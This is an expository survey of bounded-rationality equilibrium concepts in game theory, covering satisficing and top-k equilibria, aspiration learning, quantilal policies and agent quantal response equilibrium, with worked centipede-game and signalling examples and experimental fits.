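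In Ayala Arad and Ariel Rubinstein's 11–20 game, satisficing by rank and satisficing by tolerance lead to opposite predictions. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receive it. A player who asks for exactly one less than the other gets 20 more. The game has no pure Nash equilibrium, since at least one player can always gain by undercutting the other or going back up to 20. If each player may choose either of their two best replies (k = 2), the equilibria are (20,20), (19,20) and (20,19). At (20,20), 20 is each player's second-best reply, but switching to 19 would earn 39, so (20,20) is not an equilibrium under a tolerance below 19 shekels. The smallest tolerance that allows any pure equilibrium is 8, and it selects low requests such as (11,12). Arad and Rubinstein's subjects mostly asked for high amounts.

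A different concept with a similar name, the "exponential satisficing equilibrium", appears in *Strategic Interaction by Boundedly Rational Players* (2026), which gives an algorithm for computing it in games written as tables.

### What the theorems establish

A concept that lets players do worse than their best could allow almost anything, so Pradelski and Tarbush measure its precision by the share of all profiles that it rules out. The weakest version that has any effect only requires each player to avoid her worst reply. If preferences are random, a given profile passes this test with probability (1 − 1/m_1) × … × (1 − 1/m_n), where m_i is the number of player i's actions. With three actions each, the probability is 4/9 for two players and 0.0003 for twenty. Pradelski and Tarbush prove that this version rules out nearly all profiles in all but a fraction of games, and that this fraction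 shrinks exponentially with the number of players. They state no limit on the number of actions, but the result needs one. If each of n players has n² actions, the probability tends to 1 as n grows, and the concept rules out almost nothing.

The main existence result also concerns games with many players. Only about 63 percent of large random games have a pure Nash equilibrium, because the number of such equilibria approximately follows a Poisson distribution with mean 1, which is zero with probability 1/e. If any one of the n players may make a second-best reply while everyone else replies optimally, the mean rises to n + 1 and the probability that no equilibrium exists is close to zero. If only one particular player, chosen in advance, may do this, the mean is 2 and about 86 percent of games have an equilibrium. With two actions per player, the proof's bound on the approximation error is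 below 1 only when there are at least 18 players.

Pradelski and Tarbush give exact limits for small games. With two players and ten actions each, some games have no equilibrium at k = 5, but every game has one at k = 6. They also show that an equilibrium always exists when a single ranking of outcomes approximates everyone's preferences, meaning that player i's own rank for an action exceeds its rank in the common ranking by at most k_i − 1. At the top outcome of the common ranking, every action has common rank 1, so each player ranks her own action k_i or better, and the outcome is an equilibrium. For example, firms may choose production processes to avoid congested inputs and, when congestion is equal, prefer to share a process with a particular competitor. This game may have no pure Nash equilibrium, but it has an equilibrium with k = 2 for every firm.

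Players need to know very little for such an equilibrium to hold. If each player knows the others' actions and chooses one of her top k_i replies to them, the result is a satisficing equilibrium by definition, even if she knows nothing about their preferences or rationality. Players can also reach an equilibrium by adjusting their actions over time. Suppose that at random times each player picks one of her top k_i replies to the current profile, but keeps her action if nothing has changed since she last chose. When every k_i is at least 2 and the number of actions is bounded, this process reaches an equilibrium with certainty in all but an exponentially small fraction of games.

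Data can contradict the concept. If a player has the same three options on three occasions, the others act the same way each time, and she picks a different option each time, then at least one choice was her worst, so k = 2 is wrong. Pradelski and Tarbush give a fast algorithm that finds the smallest k that fits any data set. They know of no suitable data, and note that existing experiments offer too few actions for a systematic test.

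Lower standards don't generally make an equilibrium easier to find. In *Avoiding the Worst*, Ahunbay, Goldberg and colleagues (2026) study many-player games in which a compact program computes the payoffs. Deciding whether such a game has a profile in which nobody makes a worst reply is NP-complete, as it is for pure Nash equilibrium, so nobody knows a fast general method. Allowing some players to do badly can remove the difficulty. When everyone picks at random, half the players on average choose from the top half of their actions. In general, a fast randomized method can find a profile in which a share α of the players choose from the top β of their actions if α ≤ β, but the problem is NP-hard if α > β. Small game trees don't have this difficulty when players see all earlier moves, because backward induction solves them in one pass.

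### Top-k choice in a game tree

Pradelski and Tarbush study games in which each player picks a single action, and they do not develop a version of the concept for game trees. Extending it to trees requires deciding what counts as an option. The calculations below are a worked example, not results from their article.

If the options are the moves at each information set, k = 2 excludes nothing in the entry game or the centipedes, because each information set has only two moves. Even entering and then fighting is allowed. Relaxing the requirement at just one information set may still change the outcome completely. Suppose that in the four-move centipede only the agent at move 4 may make her second-best move. If she passes, passing is optimal at each earlier move, so the game goes to the end.

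Each player has three plans in the reduced strategic form, so a test that counts whole plans can exclude some of them. Each cell below gives the rank of player 1's plan, followed by the rank of player 2's.

| | Player 2 takes at 2 | Player 2 takes at 4 | Player 2 never takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 takes at 1 | (1,1) | (3,1) | (3,1) |
| Player 1 takes at 3 | (2,1) | (1,2) | (2,2) |
| Player 1 never takes | (2,3) | (2,1) | (1,2) |

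With k = 2, the six profiles without a 3 are equilibria. They include the profile in which both players always pass, and together they lead to all five endings of the game. In any three-by-three game without ties, at least a third of the profiles contain someone's worst reply, so such a game can have at most six equilibria at k = 2.

These ranks depend on how one treats ties. Against an opponent who takes at move 2, both of player 1's plans that begin by passing pay 0.20. Pradelski and Tarbush rank a plan by counting only the strictly better options, so both plans rank second and both are acceptable. If ties counted against the player, only the two profiles in which player 1 never takes and player 2 does not take at move 2 would remain. The Nash equilibrium would be excluded, because player 2's three plans all pay 0.10 when player 1 takes at once. Pradelski and Tarbush assume strict preferences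 for simplicity, and say that most of their results do not need the assumption. Ties are unavoidable in the table of a game tree, because plans that differ only at unreached moves pay the same.

The existence theorem also matters less here, because backward induction already finds a pure Nash equilibrium in games like the centipede. Top-k choice makes cooperation possible in the centipede, but it does not explain why players would cooperate rather than take at once. Pradelski and Tarbush face the same problem in the Traveler's Dilemma, a game without turns that Kaushik Basu devised to raise doubts like those about the centipede. Two players each claim between $2 and $11. Both receive the lower claim, and if the claims differ, the player who claimed less gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. The only pure Nash equilibrium is for both to claim $2, while k = 2 allows any pair of equal claims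 and four unequal pairs. Subjects in experiments tend to claim large amounts, and Pradelski and Tarbush say predicting this would take a theory of how players select among the equilibria.

### Aspirations that adjust during play

A player is satisfied with any option if her aspiration level is low enough, and with none if it is too high. Models of aspiration therefore usually let the level change with experience. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) lists several learning rules with elements of aspiration. Some converge to Nash equilibrium and others to the outcome with the highest total payoff.

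Yi (2014), in *Essays in Economic Theory*, applies the idea to game trees. The same players play a game over and over, knowing only which moves they have and what they earn. At each information set, a player keeps a current move, a valuation v of that move based on what it has earned, and a satisficing level s. After each play she updates the valuations at the information sets that play reached. If v is at least s, she repeats the move. If v is below s, she may switch to another move at random, and she lowers her level to

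(1 − w)s + wv,

where w is a random weight below some cap. Players also make two kinds of rare mistake at every information set, reached or not. They sometimes choose a random move, and sometimes shift the satisficing level towards the valuation, which is how the level can rise. Yi studies what players do in the long run as both the probability of mistakes and the cap on w go to zero.

The main result concerns what Yi calls a subgame-dominant path, where at every point the player who moves gets strictly more from staying on the path than from any other ending still possible. If a game in which players see all earlier moves has such a path, satisficing players play it in the long run. The proof resembles backward induction. The last player to move finds her best ending and raises her level to match it, then the player before her does the same, and so on back to the start. In the entry game,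 entering and accommodating is subgame-dominant. Both players get 2, which is player 1's highest possible payoff and the most player 2 can get once player 1 has entered. Satisficing players therefore reach the subgame-perfect outcome without reasoning about threats.

Every subgame-dominant path is also subgame-perfect, but in both centipedes the subgame-perfect path, taking at move 1, is not subgame-dominant. In the long game it pays player 1 only 0.40, when 6.40 is still possible. Yi describes how play could drift away from this path. While the game keeps ending at move 1, player 2 may by mistake come to plan a pass at move 2, and player 1 may come to plan to take at move 3. Neither change affects payoffs, because play never gets that far. If player 1 then passes once by mistake, the game ends at (1.60, 0.40), and both players get more than the (0.40, 0.10) they had settled for. This is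 an example, not a theorem about the centipede. In a footnote, Yi adds that player 2's level at move 2 will be above 0.40 in the long run, but that players could still settle on taking at move 1 if the cap on w stays above zero.

Yi also finds that satisficing players can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated n times. Mutual cooperation pays each player b per round, mutual defection pays c, and a player who defects alone gets b + c while the other gets nothing. In the long run, players always cooperate if nc ≤ b. Once both are used to earning nb, a path that starts with mutual defection can no longer satisfy both. With b = 10 and c = 4, the condition holds for two rounds but not for three. The condition is only sufficient. It becomes harder to meet as the game gets longer, whereas a longer game made cooperation easier in Radner's model. In the one-shot game, players can end up cooperating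 or defecting if the cap on w goes to zero, but they only defect if the cap stays fixed.

If player 1 can avoid the one-shot prisoner's dilemma by taking a payoff between b and c, mutual cooperation becomes the only long-run outcome. He will not settle for mutual defection when leaving gives him a higher payoff, or for leaving once he is used to cooperation.

Satisficing players can develop a language. In Yi's signalling games, a sender learns a fact, such as tomorrow's weather, and sends a message. The receiver acts on it, for example by taking an umbrella or sunglasses. Both earn more if the action fits the fact. Once the receiver happens to interpret a message correctly, both are satisfied and keep using it, and in the long run they almost always communicate fully. Which message stands for which fact can change over time. The result only covers players with identical interests, so it does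 not apply to the beer–quiche game, where the weak type wants player 2 to mistake him for the strong type.

### Quantilal policies for one decision maker

A player may also have reason not to choose the option that scores highest if she doubts her payoff measure. Jessica Taylor's quantilization (2015) addresses this case. The decision maker has a reference distribution over options, such as the choices people usually make, and trusts her payoff measure only for options typical of that distribution. She ranks the options by this measure and draws at random from the top fraction of the distribution.

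Suppose there are ten options with payoffs 10, 9, and so on down to 1, and the reference distribution gives each a probability of 0.1. Each option also has an unknown cost, which averages at most 1 under the reference distribution. In the worst case, one option has a cost of 10 and the others have none. A decision maker who takes the best option for certain risks the full 10, but if she chooses among the top k options with equal probability, her expected cost is at most 10/k. If she gives costs a weight of 0.2, her guaranteed value is 10 − 2 = 8 for k = 1, 9.5 − 1 = 8.5 for k = 2 and about 8.3 for k = 3, so she does best by tossing a coin between the top two options.

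Vanessa Kosoy extended this to decisions over many steps. The setting is a finite Markov decision process, in which the decision maker sees the current state and chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probabilities of the next state. Each state has a known reward R(s) and an unknown penalty P(s) ≥ 0. Write Z_π(s) for the discounted share of time that a policy π spends in state s, and σ for a reference policy. The penalty may be any function whose average under σ is at most 1. A policy is quantilal if it maximizes the expected value of R − ηP against the worst such penalty, where η is the weight on penalties. The worst penalty falls on the state that π visits most often relative to σ, so this amounts to maximizing

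Σ_s Z_π(s)R(s) − η · max_s Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s).

If π ever visits a state that σ never does, the possible penalty is unbounded. Sampling from a top fraction of states does not generally give the solution, because the transition probabilities limit how a policy can divide its time among states.

As with optimal policies, there is always a quantilal policy that is Markov, meaning that its choices depend only on the current state and the time. If the discounting is geometric, so that each step counts a constant fraction of the one before, the policy can also be stationary, meaning that its choices do not depend on time either. Unlike an optimal policy, a quantilal policy may have to randomize.

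*Computing an exact quantilal policy* gives an algorithm that finds such a policy exactly in polynomial time, assuming geometric discounting and inputs that are rational numbers. An earlier method only approximated the policy. The new algorithm solves a linear program that maximizes the guaranteed value. The variables are the discounted shares of time that the decision maker spends in each state taking each action. The constraints require these shares to fit the transition probabilities, and to be zero in any state that σ never visits. For every other state s, a further constraint keeps the guaranteed value at or below the expected reward minus η · Z_π(s)/Z_σ(s). Dividing each action's share by the total for its state gives the policy.

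A quantilal policy is an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent who chooses the penalty. The transition probabilities in that game are fixed, whereas in a game among several players they depend on the other players' policies. If the others changed their behaviour, the decision maker's best policy would change, and so would the states that her reference policy tends to visit. An equilibrium among several players would need a reference policy for each player and a set of policies that are each quantilal given the others. Kosoy's definition includes neither. It also assumes that the decision maker sees the current state, which a player at an information set with several points does not.

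## Agent quantal response equilibrium: better moves chosen more often

Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, trace the idea of quantal response to psychology experiments such as asking people which of two lights is brighter. Few people answer wrongly when the difference is large, but their answers approach a coin toss as it shrinks. Similarly, a player with quantal responses might make any available move, but she is more likely to make a move the higher its payoff. Larger mistakes are therefore less likely, without a cutoff set by a tolerance or a rank.

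*Quantal response equilibria for normal form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1995) turned this into an equilibrium concept by assuming that players respond to each other's actual behaviour, mistakes included. *Quantal Response Equilibria for Extensive Form Games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1998) extended it to game trees as agent quantal response equilibrium (AQRE).

### From noisy payoffs to choice probabilities

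Suppose a player has m options, and write u_j for the expected payoff of option j given how the others play. She acts on a disturbed version of each payoff,

û_j = u_j + e_j,

and picks the option with the highest û_j. The errors e_j average zero. Nobody else sees them, so to the other players her choice is random, with probabilities that depend on the expected payoffs. If the errors are independent draws from one extreme value distribution (a slightly lopsided bell curve), the probabilities take the logit form

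p_j = exp(λu_j) / [exp(λu_1) + … + exp(λu_m)].

When the payoffs of two options differ by x, a player picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−λx)), where the rationality parameter λ is zero or positive. At λ = 0 she picks every option equally often, and as λ grows, the probability that she picks the best one approaches 1. Since λ multiplies a payoff, its value depends on the unit of payment. A player with λ = 1.70 per dollar picks the better option 85 percent of the time when the difference is a dollar, and 54 percent of the time when it is ten cents.

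Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, give several interpretations of the errors. They may be mistakes in working out what an option is worth, or real parts of the player's payoff that the economist left out, such as a liking for fairness. In the second case, the players optimize exactly, and a quantal response equilibrium is an ordinary equilibrium of a game in which each player privately knows some of her own payoffs.

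### Quantal response at every information set

AQRE uses the agent form, in which a separate agent decides at each information set. An agent's errors arise only when its turn comes, so player 1 at move 1 of the centipede game doesn't know which errors he will make at move 3. He treats his own later choice as random, just as he treats player 2's.

Take a profile of behavioural strategies b that gives every move positive probability. Write u(a, b | I) for the mover's expected payoff from move a at information set I if everyone, including the mover herself later on, follows b afterwards. Bayes' rule supplies the probability of being at each point in I. The profile is a logit AQRE if, for every information set I and every move a there,

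b(a | I) = exp(λu(a, b | I)) / Σ exp(λu(a′, b | I)),

where the sum runs over all moves a′ at I. The strategies determine the payoffs and the payoffs determine the strategies, so an AQRE is a fixed point.

To see that an equilibrium exists, let D be the gap between the highest and lowest payoffs in the game. The formula gives each of m moves a probability of at least 1/(1 + (m − 1)e^(λD)). It maps the set of strategies that meet this minimum continuously into itself, so Brouwer's theorem guarantees a fixed point, which is an equilibrium.

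AQRE replaces sequential rationality with a statistical version, in which better moves are more likely at every information set. Since every move has positive probability, Bayes' rule determines all beliefs.

In the two-way entry game with λ = 1, player 2 gets 1 from accommodating and 0 from fighting, whatever she believes, so she accommodates with probability 0.73. Player 1 gets 1 from staying out, an average of 1.46 from entering small and an average of 2.19 from entering large, so he stays out with probability 0.17, enters small with probability 0.27 and enters large with probability 0.56. After an entry, player 2 therefore believes it was small with probability about one third.

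### The 1992 centipede experiment

The data that economists most often associate with AQRE come from McKelvey and Palfrey's 1992 experiment. Its four-move game had the same dollar payoffs as the long centipede above. A six-move version added two chances to take, for (6.40, 1.60) at move 5 and (3.20, 12.80) at move 6, and paid (25.60, 6.40) if nobody took. Another version had higher payoffs.

*Do Unto Others Before They Do Unto You* (1994), an article in Caltech's magazine *Engineering & Science*, describes the procedure. The subjects, 138 undergraduates from Caltech and Pasadena City College, played over a computer network in seven sessions and received their winnings in cash. Each kept the same role throughout, and each first mover met each second mover in the session exactly once, so nobody could use what they learned about an opponent against that opponent later.

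Only one subject took at every opportunity, and nine passed at every opportunity. A first mover who always took at once would have left with $7.00 (ten games at 40 cents plus a $3.00 show-up fee), while one subject left with $75. Later games in a session tended to end sooner, as people whose opponents had taken first began to take earlier themselves. EconPort, an economics teaching website, reports that first movers took immediately in 7 percent of the four-move games, 1 percent of the six-move games and 15 percent of the high-payoff games. Sequential equilibrium predicts 100 percent in all three.

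### Solving the centipede with errors

One can find the AQRE of the centipede game by working backwards, as with exact best replies. For the four-move game, λ = 1.70 fits the data best.

At move 4, player 2 gets 3.20 by taking and 1.60 by passing. The difference times λ is 2.72, so she takes with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2.72)) = 0.938.

At move 3, player 1 gets 1.60 by taking. Passing gives him 0.80 if player 2 then takes and 6.40 if she makes a mistake and passes, for an expected payoff of 0.938 × 0.80 + 0.062 × 6.40 = 1.15. Taking is better by 0.45, compared with 0.80 if player 2 never made mistakes, so he takes with probability 0.68.

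At move 2, player 2 gets 0.80 by taking. If she passes, she gets 0.40 if player 1 takes at move 3, and can expect 3.10 if he passes and she reaches move 4. Her expected payoff from passing is about 1.25, so passing is now her better move, and she takes with probability 0.32. At move 1, player 1 gets 0.40 by taking and can expect about 1.06 by passing, so he takes with probability 0.25.

A 6 percent chance of a mistake at the end is thus enough that passing is the better choice for both players at their first moves, which makes taking at move 1 an error in this equilibrium.

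*Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) gives corrected estimates. The table shows how often players who reached each move chose to take. The last row for each game gives the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how improbable the data are under each model, so lower is better.

| Game and move | Decisions | Observed | AQRE | Zauner's model | AQRE with altruists |
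|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four-move, 1 | 281 | 0.071 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.085 |
| Four-move, 2 | 261 | 0.383 | 0.315 | 0.301 | 0.314 |
| Four-move, 3 | 161 | 0.644 | 0.683 | 0.677 | 0.779 |
| Four-move, 4 | 57 | 0.754 | 0.938 | 0.939 | 0.937 |
| Four-move, misfit | | | 424.9 | 418.3 | 402.5 |
| Six-move, 1 | 281 | 0.007 | 0.236 | 0.186 | 0.029 |
| Six-move, 2 | 279 | 0.065 | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.057 |
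| Six-move, 3 | 261 | 0.215 | 0.240 | 0.215 | 0.088 |
| Six-move, 4 | 205 | 0.527 | 0.478 | 0.436 | 0.535 |
| Six-move, 5 | 97 | 0.73 | 0.842 | 0.814 | 0.871 |
| Six-move, 6 | 26 | 0.846 | 0.980 | 0.980 | 0.931 |
| Six-move, misfit | | | 534.0 | 506.4 | 454.4 |

(The erratum prints 0.527 for move 5 as well as move 4 of the six-move game. Its own counts, which fall from 97 players to 26, give 0.73, the figure in Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018), in *Stochastic Game Theory for Social Science*.)

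Klaus Zauner's model adds normally distributed errors to the payoffs, instead of the extreme value errors that produce the logit formula. McKelvey and Palfrey also tried a "noisy Nash" model, in which players follow the equilibrium with some probability and otherwise choose at random. The best estimate of that probability was zero in both games, so players in the fitted model choose at random at every move. Its misfit is 527.0 in the four-move game and 797.0 in the six-move game, far worse than AQRE's.

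AQRE reproduces the rise in taking as the game goes on, with a single parameter and no assumption that players care about each other. But it overpredicts early taking. In the four-move game, it predicts a 25 percent rate of taking at move 1, but subjects did so 7 percent of the time. In the six-move game, it predicts 24 percent, but subjects did so in 2 out of 281 games. Changing λ does not help, because the predicted rate at move 1 of the four-move game is at least about 23 percent for every λ.

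No single λ reproduces the observed rates in the four-move game. Given the observed rates at later moves, the rate at move 1 requires a λ of about 3.3, move 2 about 1.0 and move 4 about 0.7. The subjects were therefore more accurate at move 1 than a single λ allows and less accurate at move 4. No positive λ can produce the rate at move 3, where player 1 took 64 percent of the time although passing had the higher expected payoff. Second movers passed 14 of the 57 times they reached move 4, so player 1 could expect 0.754 × 0.80 + 0.246 × 6.40 = 2.18 from passing at move 3, against 1.60 from taking.

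This is weaker evidence against the concept than it looks. Passing at move 3 beats taking if player 2 passes at move 4 more than one time in seven, and 57 decisions are too few to be sure that she does. Taking is also safer, and a player with logarithmic utility for money would prefer it at the observed rates, whereas AQRE as fitted here assumes that players care only about average earnings.

### The size of lambda

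The best λ also differs between the games. It is 1.70 (range 1.54 to 1.87) in the four-move game and 0.61 (range 0.55 to 0.64) in the six-move game. At λ = 1.70, a player at move 6, who gives up $6.40 by passing, would pass about once in 50,000 times, but four of the 26 players who reached that move passed.

Doubling every payoff has the same effect in the logit formula as doubling λ, so play should become much more precise when the stakes rise. Quadrupling all payoffs in the four-move game while keeping λ at 1.70 raises the predicted rate of taking at move 1 from 25 to 67 percent. The observed rate rose only from 7 to 15 percent in the high-payoff version.

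Goeree and colleagues therefore also fit the data with a rule that goes back to the psychologist Duncan Luce, under which the probability of option j is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ. Choices then depend on the ratio of payoffs rather than their difference, so doubling all payoffs changes nothing. The fitted λ is 1.16, a pure number that is not comparable to 1.70. The predicted rates are 0.16, 0.27, 0.37 and 0.69 in the four-move game. In the six-move game they are 0.05 and 0.10, followed by the same four numbers, because the last four moves are the four-move game with all payoffs multiplied by four. One parameter now covers both games and fits move 1 better, but it fits move 3 of the four-move game worse, predicting 0.37 when the observed rate is 0.64. The rule also requires positive payoffs, and adding a constant to every payoff changes its predictions.

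In all these fits, λ comes from the data the model is meant to explain. *Endogenous Barriers to Learning* (2023) proposes a way to derive it from the game. Suppose players repeatedly adjust their choices to logit responses to each other's current behaviour. This process settles down when λ is low but may become unstable when λ is high. Instability makes the other players harder to predict, so each player estimates her own payoffs less accurately. The paper raises λ from zero until the process is about to become unstable, and takes the equilibrium at that point as the prediction. The applications include the centipede game, the Traveler's Dilemma and the 11–20 game.

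### Altruists, real and imitated

McKelvey and Palfrey's original explanation in 1992 was that a few players are altruists who always pass. Suppose altruists make up 5 percent of players, and everyone else is selfish, optimizes exactly and knows about them. A selfish player 2 still takes at move 4. At move 3, player 1 gains by passing only if he faces an altruist with probability above 1/7, since 0.80 + 5.60/7 = 1.60.

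In equilibrium, selfish second movers imitate altruists by passing 32 percent of the time at move 2, which makes player 1's chance of facing an altruist at move 3 exactly 1/7. Player 1 is then indifferent between taking and passing at move 3. First movers as a group take there with probability 6/7, which makes selfish second movers indifferent at move 2. Passing at move 1 gives player 1 an average of 0.69, more than the 0.40 from taking, so nobody takes there. The rates of taking at the four moves are 0, 0.65, 0.86 and 0.86. Everyone passes at move 1 as long as altruists make up at least a little over 2 percent of the population.

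McKelvey and Palfrey's version also let players make random mistakes, and it fitted the data well. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Mark Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested it on a game with two pots that began equal. Each pass moved a quarter of the smaller pot into the larger one. An altruist had no reason to pass, because the total never grew and taking at once gave the fairest split. According to Engineering & Science, more than half the games still went beyond the first move, though taking then quickly became more frequent. Quantal response fitted both experiments. A player who passes first in the constant-sum game risks only a quarter of her pot, and might gain if the opponent also errs.

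People pass in the constant-sum games even though altruism gives them no reason to, but this does not show that altruism is absent when the pile doubles. McKelvey and Palfrey's 1998 article concluded that AQRE can account for behaviour they had earlier attributed to altruism. Yet the fit is much better in the last column of the table, which combines logit errors with a small share of altruists, estimated at 4 percent in the four-move game and 3 percent in the six-move game. The possibility of meeting an altruist makes passing more valuable, so the model can explain passing with less frequent errors. The best-fitting λ almost doubles, to 3.31, and the predicted rate of taking at move 1 falls to 0.085, close to the observed 0.071.

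In the four-move game, adding this one parameter reduces the misfit by 22.4 points, when a reduction of about 2 would be significant by the usual test. That test overstates the significance because it treats all decisions as independent, although each subject made many of them. Even so, this improvement and the one of almost 80 points in the six-move game are hard to attribute to chance. Errors alone therefore probably don't explain the behavior attributed to altruists.

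### What happens as lambda grows

The logit AQRE of the four-move centipede changes with λ as follows.

| λ | Takes at move 1 | Takes at move 2 | Takes at move 3 | Takes at move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.69 |
| 1.7 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.68 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.27 | 0.60 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 5 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

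The rate of taking rises steadily only at move 4. At the earlier moves, a little more rationality makes players pass more often, because they become better at exploiting the errors that remain. As errors at later moves disappear, taking becomes the better choice at move 3, then move 2, and finally move 1, and the equilibrium approaches the sequential equilibrium of taking at every move.

Turocy (2010), in *Computing sequential equilibria using agent quantal response equilibria*, states the general result that the limit of any convergent sequence of AQREs, as λ goes to infinity, is a sequential equilibrium. The proof follows Kreps and Wilson's existence proof, with the logit formula in place of the shrinking minimum probability. Suppose that in the limit a move a pays d less than a move a′ at the same information set. From some point in the sequence onward, the gap is more than d/2, so the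 probability of a divided by that of a′ is less than e^(−λd/2), which goes to zero. So in the limit players use only optimal moves.

Many games have several sequential equilibria, and logit AQRE can be used to select one. At λ = 0, the only AQRE makes every move equally likely. For almost all payoffs, the AQREs at all values of λ form smooth curves that never cross, and one of these curves starts from this random play. The curve may bend back towards smaller λ for a stretch, but λ eventually grows without bound along it, and play converges to a single sequential equilibrium. McKelvey and Palfrey propose this equilibrium as the prediction. Redrawing the game tree in a way that most theorists consider inessential can change which equilibrium is selected.

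### Signalling games and the intuitive criterion

Sequential equilibrium restricts beliefs so little in signalling games that theorists look for further conditions. The best known is Cho and Kreps's intuitive criterion. Suppose that in some equilibrium one type of sender could not gain from an unexpected message however the receiver reacted, while another type could. The receiver should then conclude that the message came from a type that could gain. If such a type would gain from the receiver's best reply to that belief, the criterion rejects the equilibrium.

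The quiche equilibrium of the beer–quiche game fails this test, because only the strong type could gain by having beer. Logit errors also rule it out. Whatever player 2 does, the strong type's payoff gain from choosing beer over quiche is 2 points higher than the weak type's. When both types mostly have quiche and λ is large, the strong type therefore has beer by mistake about e^(2λ) times as often as the weak type, so player 2 does better not to fight beer drinkers. At λ = 2, the strong type has beer 99 percent of the time and the weak type 61 percent. Player 2 fights about 15 percent of beer drinkers and 76 percent of quiche eaters.

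The two approaches can lead to different conclusions, because the intuitive criterion depends on what a type could gain by deviating, while the frequency of logit errors depends on what she actually loses. Consider a sender who is type A with probability 0.1 and type B with probability 0.9. She can stay silent, for a payoff of 2, or apply. If she applies, the receiver accepts or rejects her, earning 1 for accepting A or rejecting B and 0 otherwise. An applicant of type A gets 3 if accepted and 0 if rejected, while one of type B gets 1.5 if accepted and 1 if rejected.

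In one sequential equilibrium, both types stay silent and the receiver would reject any applicant. The intuitive criterion rules this equilibrium out. Type B can never gain by applying, so the receiver should infer that any applicant is type A and accept, and type A would then apply. But if the receiver rejects applicants, type A loses 2 points by applying and type B only 1, so type B makes that mistake far more often. Most senders are also type B, so the receiver is right to reject. At λ = 2, type A applies 4 percent of the time and type B 13 percent, and an applicant is type A with probability 0.03. Starting from random play and raising λ leads to the silent equilibrium.

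McKelvey and Palfrey compared the logit selection with data from signalling experiments by Jeffrey Banks, Colin Camerer and David Porter and by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt. They found that it successfully predicted the patterns of behaviour, even where it conflicts with the intuitive criterion. It is reasonable that real receivers base their beliefs about rare messages on who actually sends them, and inexperienced senders do send messages that cannot benefit them.

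### Following the path by computer

Following the curve from random play to a sequential equilibrium is also a way to compute that equilibrium. A program starts at λ = 0, where the solution is random play, takes a small step along the curve, corrects the result so that it satisfies the logit equations again, and repeats.

The sequence is hard to compute because the probabilities of bad moves shrink exponentially as λ grows. At λ = 500, player 2 passes at move 4 of the centipede with probability about e^(−800), which is too small for a computer's standard number format. The program cannot round it to zero, since beliefs at rarely reached information sets depend on the ratios of such probabilities. Turocy therefore works with the logarithms of the probabilities, so the program stores −800, and a ratio of two tiny probabilities becomes a difference between two ordinary numbers. This makes it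 practical to follow the sequence far enough to get good approximations to both the strategies and the beliefs of a sequential equilibrium.

*A Sequence-Form Path-Following Method for Selecting Normal-Form Perfect Equilibria* (Hou, Cao and colleagues, 2026) applies logit responses to whole plans in the reduced strategic form. The number of plans can grow exponentially with the size of the game tree. For example, a player who might face any one of twenty separate situations, with two moves in each, has more than a million plans. The paper instead uses the sequence form, which records the probability of each sequence of a player's own moves and needs only about forty numbers in this example.

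Hou and colleagues use the fact that a logit response is an exact best reply in a modified game, where a player maximizes her expected payoff minus a cost for moving away from a reference strategy. The cost matters less as λ grows. They write this game in the sequence form and prove that, for almost all sufficiently small perturbations, a smooth path of solutions leads from the reference strategy to the limit. Players evaluate their plans as if the others made small additional mistakes, which disappear along the path. As a result, every limit is normal-form perfect, that is, it satisfies Selten's perfectness condition for whole plans. The limits of ordinary logit equilibria over whole plans are not always normal-form perfect. In numerical experiments, the method was faster than working with the table of plans.

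### Whether noise can explain anything

Haile and colleagues object that quantal response, without assumptions about the errors, is compatible with any behaviour. They prove that for any finite game in strategic form and any strategies that give every option positive probability, there are error distributions with mean zero that make those strategies a quantal response equilibrium. This remains true if the errors for different options must be independent, or if they must have the same distribution, but not if both are required.

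At move 4 of the centipede game, player 2 earns 1.60 less by passing than by taking. Suppose that her error for taking is always zero, while her error for passing is +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1. Both errors average zero, but passing looks better to her by 0.40 nine times out of ten, so she chooses the worse move 90 percent of the time. More generally, for any p strictly between 0 and 1, if her error for passing is +2 with probability p and −2p/(1 − p) otherwise, she passes with probability p.

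A good fit in a single game therefore means little unless the researcher has restricted the errors beforehand. Haile and colleagues add that this is not an argument against the concept, and that the usual assumption of independent, identically distributed errors rules out some behaviour. They recommend testing quantal response across related games while limiting how the errors may vary between them. The logit version does poorly on this test in the two centipede games because the estimates of λ are so far apart.

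Goeree and colleagues' 2005 article responds by dropping the errors and placing conditions directly on the response function. A regular quantal response equilibrium is a fixed point of response functions that satisfy four axioms:

- Interiority: every option has positive probability.
- Continuity: choice probabilities vary continuously with expected payoffs.
- Responsiveness: raising an option's expected payoff, with the others unchanged, raises its probability.
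- Monotonicity: an option with a higher expected payoff has a higher probability.

Continuity is enough for existence, again by Brouwer's theorem. Monotonicity excludes the example above, because player 2 would have to take at least half the time at move 4. Independent, identically distributed errors always satisfy monotonicity but are not necessary. Goeree and colleagues reported in 2018 that if a player has K options, the regular equilibria occupy at most 1/K! of the space of possible behaviour. Monotonicity requires the options to have the same order by probability as by payoff, and K options can have K! orders. With two options at each information set, as in the centipede, this excludes only half the possible behaviour at each move, but the share that remains halves with every additional move. The choices at move 3 would violate monotonicity if the 14 passes at move 4 represent what player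 1 could really expect.

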